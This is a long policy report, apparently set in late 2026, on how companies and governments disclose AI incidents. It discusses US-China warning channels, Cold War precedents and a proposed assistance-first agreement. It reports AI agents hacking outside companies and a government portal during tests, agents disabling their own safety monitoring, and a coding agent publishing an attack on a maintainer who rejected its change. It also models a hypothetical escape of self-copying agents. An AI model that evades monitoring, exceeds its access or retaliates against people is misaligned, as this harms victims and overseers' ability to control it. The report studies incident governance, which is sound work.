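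OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it "wanted to understand more of the facts", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Kwon said the company had since learned that it was better to inform people even with partial information. A company facing possible charges would rather give this explanation than admit it was afraid. But wanting the facts and fearing the response are hard to separate, since a company that expects an angry response has more reason to check its facts before reporting.

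A company that fears what it might find may also search less thoroughly, and so take longer to detect an incident. OpenAI began reviewing its old test runs only after the Hugging Face break-in had become public. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the review, using AI models to search about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data. The embarrassing incident made OpenAI look harder, but a company that hadn't faced a public scandal might have left its old records alone.

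### Reporting since July

Companies have disclosed more incidents since the summer. After OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta revealed that their own agents had hacked companies during tests, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. In September OpenAI introduced a voluntary scheme for disclosing misalignment, meaning unintended behaviour by its models. The scheme began with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months, according to OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*.

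By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). It had also told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. On 20 October it described two more cases in which agents had weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

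Some of these disclosures came after Australia publicly rebuked OpenAI and raised the possibility of criminal charges. Anthropic reported the visa applications about two weeks after that rebuke. The criticism therefore did not stop either company from reporting.

The rise in published cases doesn't prove that companies became more willing to report. OpenAI was searching its records far more thoroughly than before, so it had more to disclose. Its agents may also have misbehaved more often as they became more capable. The companies choose which cases to publish, and outsiders don't know how many they leave out.

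OpenAI's email to Services Australia is more telling, because Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without it. Under the reporting inequality, a company that is unlikely to be caught should stay silent unless it expects a small penalty or a large benefit from reporting. OpenAI may have expected Australia to react more mildly than it did, worried about leaks from its own staff, or wanted a reputation for openness while governments were deciding how to regulate it. It may also simply have thought it owed Australia a warning. It isn't clear from the email which of these mattered most.

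Google was less forthcoming about a similar incident. According to Fischer and Presta, one of its Gemini models hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and Google waited nearly two months to tell the public. It did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, though it may have told the three companies sooner.

California's suit could provide a better test. If it discourages OpenAI from disclosing incidents, the company's reports should become rarer, later or vaguer than those of similar companies that have not been sued. But the suit is less than three weeks old, and most of the published cases came before it. OpenAI might also report fewer incidents because new safeguards prevent them, so a fair comparison would have to account for how much each company tests its agents and how closely it monitors them.

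### From companies to governments

Companies are under several pressures to disclose AI incidents, while a government that loses control of a military system faces no comparable set. A court can order a company that hides an incident to hand over its records, and its employees can take what they know to a competitor or a newspaper. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public in October, and companies that do so must tell investors about serious risks. Both Anthropic and OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome compulsory reporting of AI incidents, which would put their competitors under the same duty.

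In other ways companies have more to fear, because a court can make them pay damages, while few countries could make the United States or China pay. If fear of punishment were the main reason for silence, powerful governments should be more willing to report than companies. The secrecy of their military and intelligence work suggests that other motives, such as protecting their methods and hiding their weaknesses, matter at least as much.

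Australia also directed its response at OpenAI, and the measures it announced after the Medicare breach included none against the United States. The American government faced almost no consequences as the home state, which suggests that it would have risked little if it had warned Australia itself. But the breach did minor damage, the two countries are close allies, and there was a private company to blame. If a government laboratory had run the agent, Australia would have had to direct its complaint at the government.

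Governments may shield their leading companies by keeping quiet about incidents that would damage them abroad, but there is little evidence that the United States did so in 2026. The federal government relied on voluntary reporting through the summer and insisted on immediate disclosure only after a model had reached the government's own systems. That would fit a government that cared more about American victims than foreign ones. But the task force that made the demand was only five days old, so it did not exist when the Medicare breach came to light. It also told Anthropic to be open with all "the entities involved", which could include foreign ones. California's suit shows that officials who protect a company in one part of government can't always restrain another part.

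A home government's silence also matters less when the company warns foreign victims directly, as OpenAI did in Australia. To keep an incident secret, the government would have to persuade the company to stay quiet too. That would be easier where the state controls the AI laboratories, or where military contracts forbid the company to disclose incidents.

Direct warnings may also work less well between rivals. If the portal had belonged to the Chinese government, Chinese officials might have thought the breach was American espionage and OpenAI's email was a cover story. OpenAI might have consulted the US government before sending the email, and US officials would then have had to decide whether to reveal what an unreleased American model could do. The United States and China were still discussing a channel for such warnings in September, so OpenAI would have had to find its own way to deliver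 the warning.

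## Whether rival governments can believe a promise of help

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a standing channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Neither government has said publicly what it would do after receiving a warning. A promise of help would be hard to believe anyway, because each country may gain from the other's accidents. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged some warnings during the Cold War without promising help or leniency, mainly because the warnings also protected the government that sent them.

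### From proposal to agreement

After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would start a dialogue on AI. On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Chinese state media said only that the two had discussed AI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out export controls on chips, the main AI dispute between the two countries.

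Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. On 25 September the White House announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), China's State Council confirmed both the next day in nearly the same words but used the term "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

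China's commerce ministry counted the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue and said it took place within the regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The trade talks gave the two sides a quick way to start, but a tariff dispute could interrupt the dialogue if it remains part of those talks.

### The November statements

The channel was still a plan on 10 November, when Bessent said in a speech that the countries were establishing a direct way for either to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its models (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

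Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, reproduced in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi's call for closer coordination on AI's security risks but does not mention the channel. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

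The next round of the AI dialogue was due by the end of November. Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as a future event on 24 November, and by 5 December there was no public sign that it had taken place or that the channel was working. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

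### Undefined incidents and responses

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the public statements do not specify which incidents call for a warning or what the warning must contain. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that they do not specify who would staff the line or what either government should do after an alert. That article cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

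Setting a threshold will be difficult. Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) suggest covering events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response. That definition might leave out the escape in the hypothetical case, as might much of the law on company reports.

The definition might also miss dangerous mistakes in which no AI system escapes control. CNN reported in September that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring because an AI chatbot had wrongly identified its cargo as parts for nuclear weapons. Aircraft were in the air when someone found the error, according to *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026). China would have wanted an explanation at once if the boarding had gone ahead. But the chatbot was working under human direction, so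 a channel limited to loss of control would not have covered the incident.

The published agreement has no rules on what follows a warning, and this gap matters most to a government that fears punishment. The agreement doesn't prohibit the recipient from responding with new sanctions or require it to send help.

### How a rival could exploit an admission

A government may sincerely promise restraint today but have good reason to break the promise later, and no higher authority can make it keep the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon argued in 1995 that it can lead states to fight even when both would be better off with a bargain. It could also lead a government to stay silent about an AI control failure even when both sides would gain from a warning.

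If China admitted losing control of a model, the United States might be tempted to tighten chip controls. Bessent already argues that American laboratories must keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The admission would give American officials who want stricter controls a new argument. They could present the controls as protective and maintain that they had kept their promise not to punish. China could likewise use an American admission to justify export controls of its own. Its ministries have already proposed controls on 23 AI-related technologies, partly because of the risk that AI could escape control.

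A rival could also use the accident to gather intelligence. A useful warning has to describe the system and the machines it has reached, which may reveal what the laboratory can build and where its security is weak. The rival might then probe the damaged network while its owners are repairing it, or sabotage the project.

In April 2001, an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing at a Chinese air base. China released the crew after eleven days but kept the plane for about three months, examined its secret equipment and sent the plane back in pieces. A government asked to let foreign technicians into an AI laboratory would worry that a rival would take advantage of the access in the same way.

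Leaders may also break a promise because of politics at home. A US president who wanted to keep a Chinese accident quiet could face demands from Congress for sanctions, and a successor might publish the details. Ministers in the reporting country therefore have to judge whether the people who made the promise meant it and whether they will stay in charge.

### How much trust a report requires

In the starting case from the earlier sections, the ministry loses an expected 25 units by staying silent. Suppose a rival promises to reduce the failure penalty from 40 to 20 and send help worth 10 if the ministry reports. The ministry then loses a net 10 units by reporting if the rival keeps its word, but 40 if the rival imposes the full penalty and sends no help. The ministry should report only if it thinks the rival is more than 50 percent likely to keep the promise.

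If a rival that broke its word would also exploit what it had learned, causing a further loss of 30 units, the ministry would have to be more than 75 percent sure that the rival would keep its word. Ministers might have that much confidence in an ally, but are unlikely to have it in a country that tightened its chip controls three days before a friendly summit.

The ministry might still report if it expected help from someone else. It could also leave out the details most useful to a rival, though a vaguer warning would help less in stopping the agents.

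### The value of hearing about the next accident

A rival's main reason to keep its promise is that it will want to hear about the next accident too, and the other state may never admit another if the rival exploits the first admission.

Suppose a rival would gain 30 units by exploiting another country's admission, while a timely warning of that country's next accident would save it 80. If the rival expects one such accident every five years, warnings are worth an average of 16 units a year to it. Leaders who value each year at 80 percent of the year before would value all future warnings at 64 units, so they would keep the promise. Leaders who expect to leave office soon, and value each year at only half the year before, would value them at 16 units and break the promise.

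Good intelligence also weakens this incentive. If the rival's spies would discover three quarters of the accidents anyway, leaders with the longer outlook would value future warnings at only 16 as well. So the rivals best able to detect an accident may have the least reason to go easy on a government that admits one, although governments also gain the least by hiding accidents from them.

The calculation assumes that a betrayed government would stop sending warnings. It might continue, since it could need to explain its next accident to avoid retaliation. The United States and China have an advantage over many pairs of countries because both have leading laboratories and either could be the next to need leniency. A small country that reports an accident to a great power can't offer much in return.

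### A warning that looks like cover for an attack

The recipient also has to decide whether to believe the warning. If AI agents from China break into an American government network, a call from Beijing about an accident could be honest or an attempt to delay the American response to a deliberate attack. American and Chinese security experts in an unofficial dialogue have warned that governments might have only minutes to decide, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

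Suppose American officials think there is a 70 percent chance that the intrusion is an attack. They believe that China would call nine times out of ten after a real accident, and three times out of ten after an attack, to disguise it. If China calls, they should lower their estimate to about 44 percent, which is still far too high for them to relax.

The government receiving the call would learn more if the call would ruin a real attack, for example by listing the machines the agents had entered. If an attacker would make such a call only once in twenty attacks, the chance of an attack falls to about 11 percent. American technicians could check the list on their own machines without running any Chinese software. A warning is also easier to believe if it arrives before the recipient has noticed anything.

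A rival may be able to exploit the same details that make a warning believable. The government giving the warning can list the compromised machines while revealing relatively little, because the recipient owns them. It can usually wait to explain fully how the agents escaped, which would reveal much more.

### Advice on what kind of channel to build

Karson and Koh would limit their voluntary channel to technical facts about shared dangers such as malfunctions, theft by criminals and loss of control. They want civilian agencies to run it, because governments often cut military contacts when relations worsen. They suggest the State Department for the American side, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main link to the AI laboratories. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's lead AI regulator.

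They also want regular exchanges between emergencies, so that the people at each end know one another and the equipment works. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) likewise argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. Another IAPS proposal, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommends a standing dialogue with regular meetings and a narrow scope. Godek and Elmgren say the two countries can sustain such talks when both get something useful from them. According to EconoTimes, the Brookings researcher Kyle Chan suggests starting with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

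Others want the two governments to agree on more than a line. The experts in the unofficial dialogue also propose keeping AI away from nuclear systems and requiring human control over serious cyberattacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. Swaine (2024), in *Avoiding the Abyss*, a study of how the two countries handle crises in general, proposes agreed guidelines, a shared manual, a joint working group and more regular links between military units. These are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the new channel is also one, and that because it has no enforcement or verification, it should be judged by whether it reduces misunderstanding.

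玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by an online account linked to Chinese state television, goes further and argues for binding duties. It says the channel can't rest on a verbal agreement and calls for rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and on what happens to a government that fails to report. In this report's terms, the last of these would be a concealment penalty. The commentary does not set out a matching promise of leniency for governments that do report.

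Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, considers the channel a good first step but notes that it comes into use only after something has gone wrong. Abiri wants the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

Binding duties to warn would probably have little effect on the two strongest powers, since neither could easily penalise the other for staying silent. They could still help inside each government, because an official with a clear duty to send a warning within a day does not have to persuade a minister to volunteer it. A voluntary warning line is easier to agree on and requires less trust, but a frightened government can choose not to use it.

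A broader agreement also looks distant. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump, in Shenzhen, opposed global rules that could constrain AI. China wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, a foreign ministry spokesperson said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

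### The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents

The Cold War is a closer precedent for warnings about loss of control than for help. On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The weapon's owner had to try to make it harmless or destroy it. Each side would also report unidentified objects on its missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if they could create the same risk. They would send urgent messages mainly over the hotline they had set up in 1963, after slow communications made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous.

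The agreement offered no leniency, help or compensation, and it set no penalty for silence. These incentives were unnecessary because a government whose missile had gone off by accident would already want to tell the other side it was an accident, since that was the best way to avoid being attacked in return.

The clearest example of such a warning came in October 1986, when an explosion near Bermuda crippled K-219, a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles. Within about a day, Mikhail Gorbachev told Ronald Reagan about the accident and said there was no danger of a nuclear explosion or an accidental launch. The United States offered help, but the Soviet Union declined it and the submarine sank. The Soviet government had hidden Chernobyl from other countries five months earlier. This time it was about to hold a summit with the United States, and it could not have hidden a burning submarine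 so close to the American coast. Gorbachev may have sent the message more for those reasons than because of the 1971 agreement.

There is no well-known case in which either government used the agreement to report a nuclear accident that the other could not have noticed. The agreement is therefore weak evidence of whether a rival would admit an AI accident inside its own laboratory. It gives more reason to expect a warning about AI agents that have already reached the other country's military networks, because the state they came from would then have its own urgent reason to call.

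### The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships and aircraft often harassed each other, and some ships collided. In May 1972 the two countries agreed on rules for these encounters. Ships had to stay clear of each other's formations and signal their intentions, and they could not simulate attacks by aiming their weapons. The navies would exchange information about collisions through their naval attachés and meet every year to review problems.

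Dangerous encounters became less common afterwards. Better relations explain some of the improvement, but the arrangement's yearly meetings continued even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when the United States cut most other military contacts.

It helped that each navy was sometimes the offender and sometimes the victim, so both benefited from the rules. It also helped that naval officers who understood the problems handled complaints in private, without having to defend their country's foreign policy. They had reason not to dismiss a fair complaint, because they would be making their own complaints to the same people the next year.

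The agreement still could not settle political disputes. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters the Soviet Union claimed. The incidents the agreement handled were also visible to both sides, so neither had to reveal a secret. For AI, it is most useful as a model for handling small incidents in which one country's agents have turned up on the other's machines. Engineers could deal with these quietly and build some trust before a serious accident.

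### Lines that carry routine messages

Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, discusses a third model, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. The centers are staffed around the clock and exchange written notices required by arms control agreements, such as warnings of missile tests. Al-Sayed thinks an AI channel could follow this model if it avoided the original's limitations.

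The line has kept working between hostile governments. Russia suspended its part in the last major nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023 but said it would keep giving notice of missile launches. In November 2024 it used the line to warn the United States shortly before firing a new type of ballistic missile at Ukraine. But a launch notice prevents a dangerous misunderstanding, admits no failure, and does the sender almost no harm, so the line's record is weak evidence that governments would use a similar one to report embarrassing accidents.

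A warning must also reach the people who need it. In 1995 Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket launch, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible American missile, and the alert reached the nuclear command and President Boris Yeltsin. A US-China channel run by diplomats could fail the same way if nobody passed its messages to the technicians defending the networks.

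In *Lost Signals*, Murphy (2026) asks whether leaders can still trust crisis hotlines now that new technologies threaten them. The question matters especially for AI because escaped agents might disrupt the line or forge a message.

### American calls that China did not answer

The record between the United States and China is poorer. Calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and again after the Hainan collision in 2001, according to Karson and Koh. A separate military line needs 48 hours' notice for a call, which would be far too slow for most AI emergencies.

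China also cut several military contacts after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon over its coast the following February, China's defence minister did not take a call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, according to Lawfare. China's defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. American officials also use contacts as leverage. The secretary of state postponed a visit to Beijing over the same balloon.

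Fear of punishment does not explain these silences well. In 1999 the United States had made the mistake and was calling to apologise, so China had nothing to confess. Chinese leaders may have wanted time to agree on a position, or to show their anger by refusing to talk. Either motive could stop a warning about an AI accident from getting through, even if the sender was willing to disclose it.

In an interview for the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024), an analyst named Zhao says that China usually favours private, direct contact when it wants to calm a crisis. It has often used third parties where no direct line existed. This suggests that China avoids talks that look like a concession, and might accept a quiet technical message more readily than a call between ministers.

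A written message can also arrive even if nobody wants to talk. If the laboratory in the hypothetical case were Chinese, a duty officer in Washington could read its list of infected machines and start a search before either president had decided what to say. The search would help the United States whether or not it trusted China's account. China would still have to accept the risk of sending the list. A promise of leniency would be more believable if the United States had already handled several smaller reports without exploiting them.

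## What an assistance-first agreement would contain

An assistance-first agreement would bring a government help as soon as it reported an AI incident, and would limit or postpone questions of fault. No governments are publicly known to have made one for AI. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) refers to the 1986 convention on nuclear warnings in its proposal for a global AI framework. The companion convention on assistance is a possible model for providing help. Neither treaty protects a reporting state from punishment, so an AI agreement would have to add that protection.

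### Which incidents a government must report

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, began with 27 possible criteria for deciding when an incident needs more than a national response. They kept eight and arranged them as a flowchart of questions. Assessors answer these in order, then escalate the incident to an international response, alert other countries, or discard it.

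1. Did AI help cause the incident? If the evidence is unclear, the incident stays in the process while investigators look further.
2. Is the AI system in scope? Gomez and colleagues would exclude no field, not even the military.
3. Does the incident call for immediate escalation? It does if an AI system has given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone has taken the files of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed that they are contained, or if the developer lacks a confirmed ability to intervene, correct or shut down the system.
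4. Is it part of a pattern? Incidents count together if they share a cause and fall within 30 to 90 days of each other, depending on the kind of cause.
5. Has it done severe harm, meaning level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Do countries need to work together to contain it or to warn those exposed?
7. Has it done irreversible harm with consequences in other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that reveals a weakness other developers or countries may share?

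A yes to question 5, 6 or 7 leads to escalation, and a yes to question 8 leads to an alert. Loss of control comes before any question about harm because, as Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, it may be too late to prevent the worst of the damage by the time someone confirms it.

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten documented incidents. They escalated five: espionage by state-backed hackers using Anthropic's coding tool, the mass production of sexualised fake images with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm among chatbot users, a Russian influence campaign, and a Russian effort to plant disinformation in AI training data. They discarded three: an alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role, Israeli military targeting, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting. The targeting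 case fell under a military exemption, but they suggest referring such cases elsewhere instead of dropping them.

The remaining two incidents led to alerts. One was an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, and the other came closest to loss of control. In February 2026, a coding agent proposed a change to a piece of software. After a maintainer rejected it, the agent researched the maintainer and published a blog post accusing them of bias. Gomez and colleagues judged that the case did not meet the condition for immediate escalation, because the agent had stayed within its computing environment and its developer could still intervene. They rated the harm at level 2 or 3 because it fell on one person, but sent an alert because similar agents could do worse.

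That judgement is open to doubt. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model it ran on, so nobody could confirm that the developer was able to intervene. Under a strict reading of the third question, a hostile blog post would therefore have qualified for an international emergency response.

An agreement could avoid this by requiring a report when a system may have entered computers abroad without permission and nobody has shown that they can stop it. The escape in the hypothetical case would qualify on the first evening. The Medicare breach would probably have led only to an alert, because OpenAI could presumably have stopped its agent once it noticed. Alerts would still go to the victim but would not start the emergency procedure.

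A laboratory might avoid reporting by claiming that it could stop its agents at any time. The agreement should therefore accept this claim only if the laboratory has stopped every copy it knows about. Governments might prefer a narrower trigger for reporting to avoid false alarms, but Stix and colleagues point out that a strict definition can exclude systems that are easy to bring back under control.

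### The deadline

The government should send a first notice within 24 hours after any responsible public body learns of the incident. Under the International Health Regulations, assessment and notification can take three days. If agents doubled in number every 12 hours, they would multiply 64-fold in three days but only fourfold in one.

Few governments will understand an AI accident within a day, so the first notice should require only the time of discovery, the network addresses the agents are known to have reached, any signs others can use to recognise them, and the name of someone to call. The government could correct any of this later without penalty.

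If the reporting deadline starts when officials learn of an incident, they have a reason to avoid learning of it. Members could reduce this problem by requiring laboratories to report incidents to their own governments within hours and to log what agents did and what permissions they had. Automated monitoring would not be enough. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Engineers therefore need a way to start a report even when no alarm has gone off.

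### Who receives the report

The notice should go directly to the governments whose computers may be affected, with a copy to a small technical desk staffed around the clock. The desk would share signs of the agents' activity with other members, find helpers and record who knew what and when. It also needs contacts at cloud companies, which may have some of the warning signs in their data.

The desk should have no power to punish. The Future Society notes that governments designed their AI safety institutes to give technical support, and that enforcement powers would undermine the cooperation that gives the institutes access to companies' models. The experts at its meeting also proposed having trusted intermediaries collect sensitive reports and share them without identifying the source, which would suit near misses but not emergencies.

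The United States and China may not trust a shared desk with news of an accident. They could send each other the full notice through their planned channel and give the desk only what other countries need to protect themselves. Other countries would then depend on two rivals for a warning, so the agreement should require the two to send it to the desk within a few hours.

### What stays confidential

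A reporting government should have to share whatever others need to find and stop the agents. It could withhold the model itself, its training methods and the purpose of the project. *Physical AI* (2026), a paper on AI that acts in the physical world, sets a similar test for cooperation, which is whether countries can investigate an incident across borders without losing track of who was responsible or needlessly exposing sensitive information.

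The safest way to help others recognise an agent is to share a file fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's contents. A technician can use it to check whether a server holds the same file without seeing the original. But if the agent changes a single character in the file, the fingerprint no longer matches. A description of the agent's behaviour would be harder to evade, but a rival would learn more from it.

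Secrecy can also protect careless governments from being held to account by their own citizens. The agreement could address this by requiring that affected organisations be told at once and that a factual account be published after, say, 90 days. The news may well come out sooner, since hundreds of technicians would be looking for the agents, so a government could use confidentiality to gain some time but couldn't count on it to protect its reputation.

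### What help arrives

Help has to be ready before an accident, but The Future Society reports that many organisations have never tested their response plans. Members would need to hold exercises, name their response teams and decide beforehand whether a cloud company may act on a foreign government's request.

| Help | What it does | What it may expose |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition signs | Let others search for the agents by file fingerprint, network address, account name or typical commands | The system's abilities and the weaknesses it exploits |
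| Closing of cloud accounts | Stops copies on rented servers and saves their disks as evidence | Records of the company's other customers |
| Forensic teams | Work out how the agents got in and whether any remain | The laboratory's code and weak points in government networks |
| Emergency computing and network support | Keeps hospitals, banks and other services running while technicians disconnect infected machines | Data that the government moves to foreign servers |
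| Money | Pays for overtime, repairs and some of the trade lost to network blocks | Little, apart from proof of the losses |

The reporting government could keep foreign teams out of the laboratory. Its own technicians would search the laboratory's machines, while foreign teams searched infected servers elsewhere and compared results with the technicians. This would be slower than a joint search, and the foreign teams would have to trust what those technicians told them. A government could invite the foreign teams in if it thought their help was worth the secrets it might lose.

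Emergency computing could also make governments more willing to order a shutdown. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorise one if they know the country can cope with the damage. For example, a ministry that can borrow servers for its hospitals has less reason to leave infected ones running.

Helping a reporting state would protect poorer countries' own networks, but their taxpayers may still object to paying to clean up after another country's advanced laboratory. An agreement could let poorer members bill the other members for their costs. A wealthy reporting state could also repay its helpers later, as long as arranging payment did not delay the help.

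### How long protective measures may last

Neighbouring states should be free to block any address, account or machine for as long as it is on the list of known infections. Wider measures, such as a block on all traffic from the reporting country, should lapse after 72 hours unless a panel of technical experts from uninvolved countries recommends renewing them. The panel would then review any renewed measures every week.

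The appropriate measures depend on the type of accident. For accidental loss of control, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, automatic interventions that operators prepare in advance and can quickly reset, like a trading halt on a stock exchange. If the accident comes from several systems reacting to one another, disconnecting them from each other may be enough. An AI system that actively resists would require stronger measures and much more checking before anyone relaxed them.

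A fixed time limit could force a country to lower its defences while copies of the agents remain, so the panel could renew a measure as often as the evidence supported it. Proof that no copies are left may never be available, so the panel would need another standard for deciding when to stop. Gomez and colleagues borrow an idea from the clean-up of polluted land, where regulators may accept some remaining contamination. Where full recovery isn't feasible, they propose agreeing on a target state at which an incident counts as dealt with. For escaped agents, the target might be two weeks of agreed searches that find nothing new.

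Few governments would let foreign experts overrule them on national security, so the panel's findings could be advisory. But a country that kept a wide block against the panel's advice would owe the reporting state compensation for the trade lost from then on. Large countries might refuse to pay, but the finding would still make it harder for them to present a punishment as a precaution.

### What the safe harbour covers

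A government that reported in time and cooperated would be safe from sanctions, export bans and countermeasures over the incident. Other members could not use its report as an admission of fault. The protection would cover only the state, which could still fine or prosecute the laboratory under its own law.

The agreement would not protect a state from penalties for everything an accident revealed. If AI agents escaped from a weapons project that a treaty forbids, other states could still respond to the project. A government with such a project would still have a reason to hide the accident, as the Soviet Union did after the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, but forgiving the project would weaken the ban.

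Leniency may also make governments careless. Following Kaplow and Shavell's argument, members could charge each reporting state a fixed sum, small enough that the state would still be better off reporting. The money would go to the victims. The charge would not depend on who they were, so no single trading partner could raise it.

### What forfeits it

A government should lose the protection if it released the agents on purpose, knowingly sends false information, destroys logs or obstructs the search abroad. Honest mistakes should not count. A government that reports late should lose protection gradually, perhaps a fifth for each day after the deadline, so that if it misses the first day it still has a reason to report on the second.

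Help should continue even if the government forfeits its protection. The neighbours still need to find the agents, and withdrawing the forensic team would punish those neighbours as well.

A rival could try to escape its own promise by accusing the reporting state of cheating. The agreement should therefore require members to keep the safe harbour in place until the panel finds against that state. The panel can't compel a great power to wait, so the first members would probably be allies or middle-sized countries that depend on one another's trade.

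### Which terms change the decision

The reporting inequality shows how these terms might work together when an accident is easy to hide. A safe harbour lowers the failure penalty only for governments that report, so it helps to write R for the costs that a reporting government still bears. Reporting then costs it R − B, and it does better by reporting when

R − B < d(F + C).

Suppose the chance of discovery (d) is 10 percent, the concealment penalty (C) is 10 units and the full failure penalty (F) is 40, made up of 20 for punishment, 12 for protective measures and 8 for lost reputation. Time limits would reduce the 12 units for protective measures to 4. Help (B) is worth 10 units without an agreement and 20 with one.

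| Terms in force | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 5 | Stays silent |
| Concealment penalty doubled | 30 | 6 | Stays silent |
| Time limits only | 22 | 5 | Stays silent |
| More help only | 20 | 5 | Stays silent |
| Safe harbour only | 10 | 5 | Stays silent |
| Time limits and more help | 12 | 5 | Stays silent |
| Safe harbour and time limits | 2 | 5 | Reports |
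| Safe harbour and more help | 0 | 5 | Reports |
| All three | −8 | 5 | Reports |

No single change is enough. The safe harbour has the largest effect, but it works only if the agreement also limits protective measures or offers more help. Increasing the penalty for concealment has almost no effect when discovery is this unlikely.

With the three terms together, the government gains 8 units by reporting. Members could charge it up to 13 units before silence became as attractive as reporting. At this discovery probability, Kaplow and Shavell's rule gives a charge of 5 units, so members could impose it and the government would still report.

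The ranking depends on whether ministers are more afraid of punishment, such as sanctions, or of protective measures, such as neighbours cutting their country's data links. If punishment made up 12 of the 40 units and protective measures 20, and time limits still reduced the latter to 4, the safe harbour and extra help would no longer be enough together, but time limits and extra help would be.

### The first 72 hours under two regimes

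Suppose that agents from the laboratory in the hypothetical case are on 40 foreign machines when its engineers discover the escape, and that they double every 12 hours as long as nobody abroad is looking for them. The table compares what happens if the neighbours impose sanctions on any state that reports an escape with what happens if they have signed an assistance-first agreement. The number of infected machines is in brackets.

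| Time | Sanctions on report | Assistance first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | The ministry's lawyers advise it to wait. (50) | The ministry sends a first notice with the addresses it knows and two file fingerprints. (50) |
| 12 hours | The laboratory searches quietly but can't inspect machines it does not own. (80) | Cloud companies have closed the rented accounts and saved their disks. (45) |
| 24 hours | The ministry forbids staff to discuss the escape. (160) | One neighbour blocks all traffic from the country. A forensic team finds altered copies that the fingerprints missed, and the desk sends out new signs. (30) |
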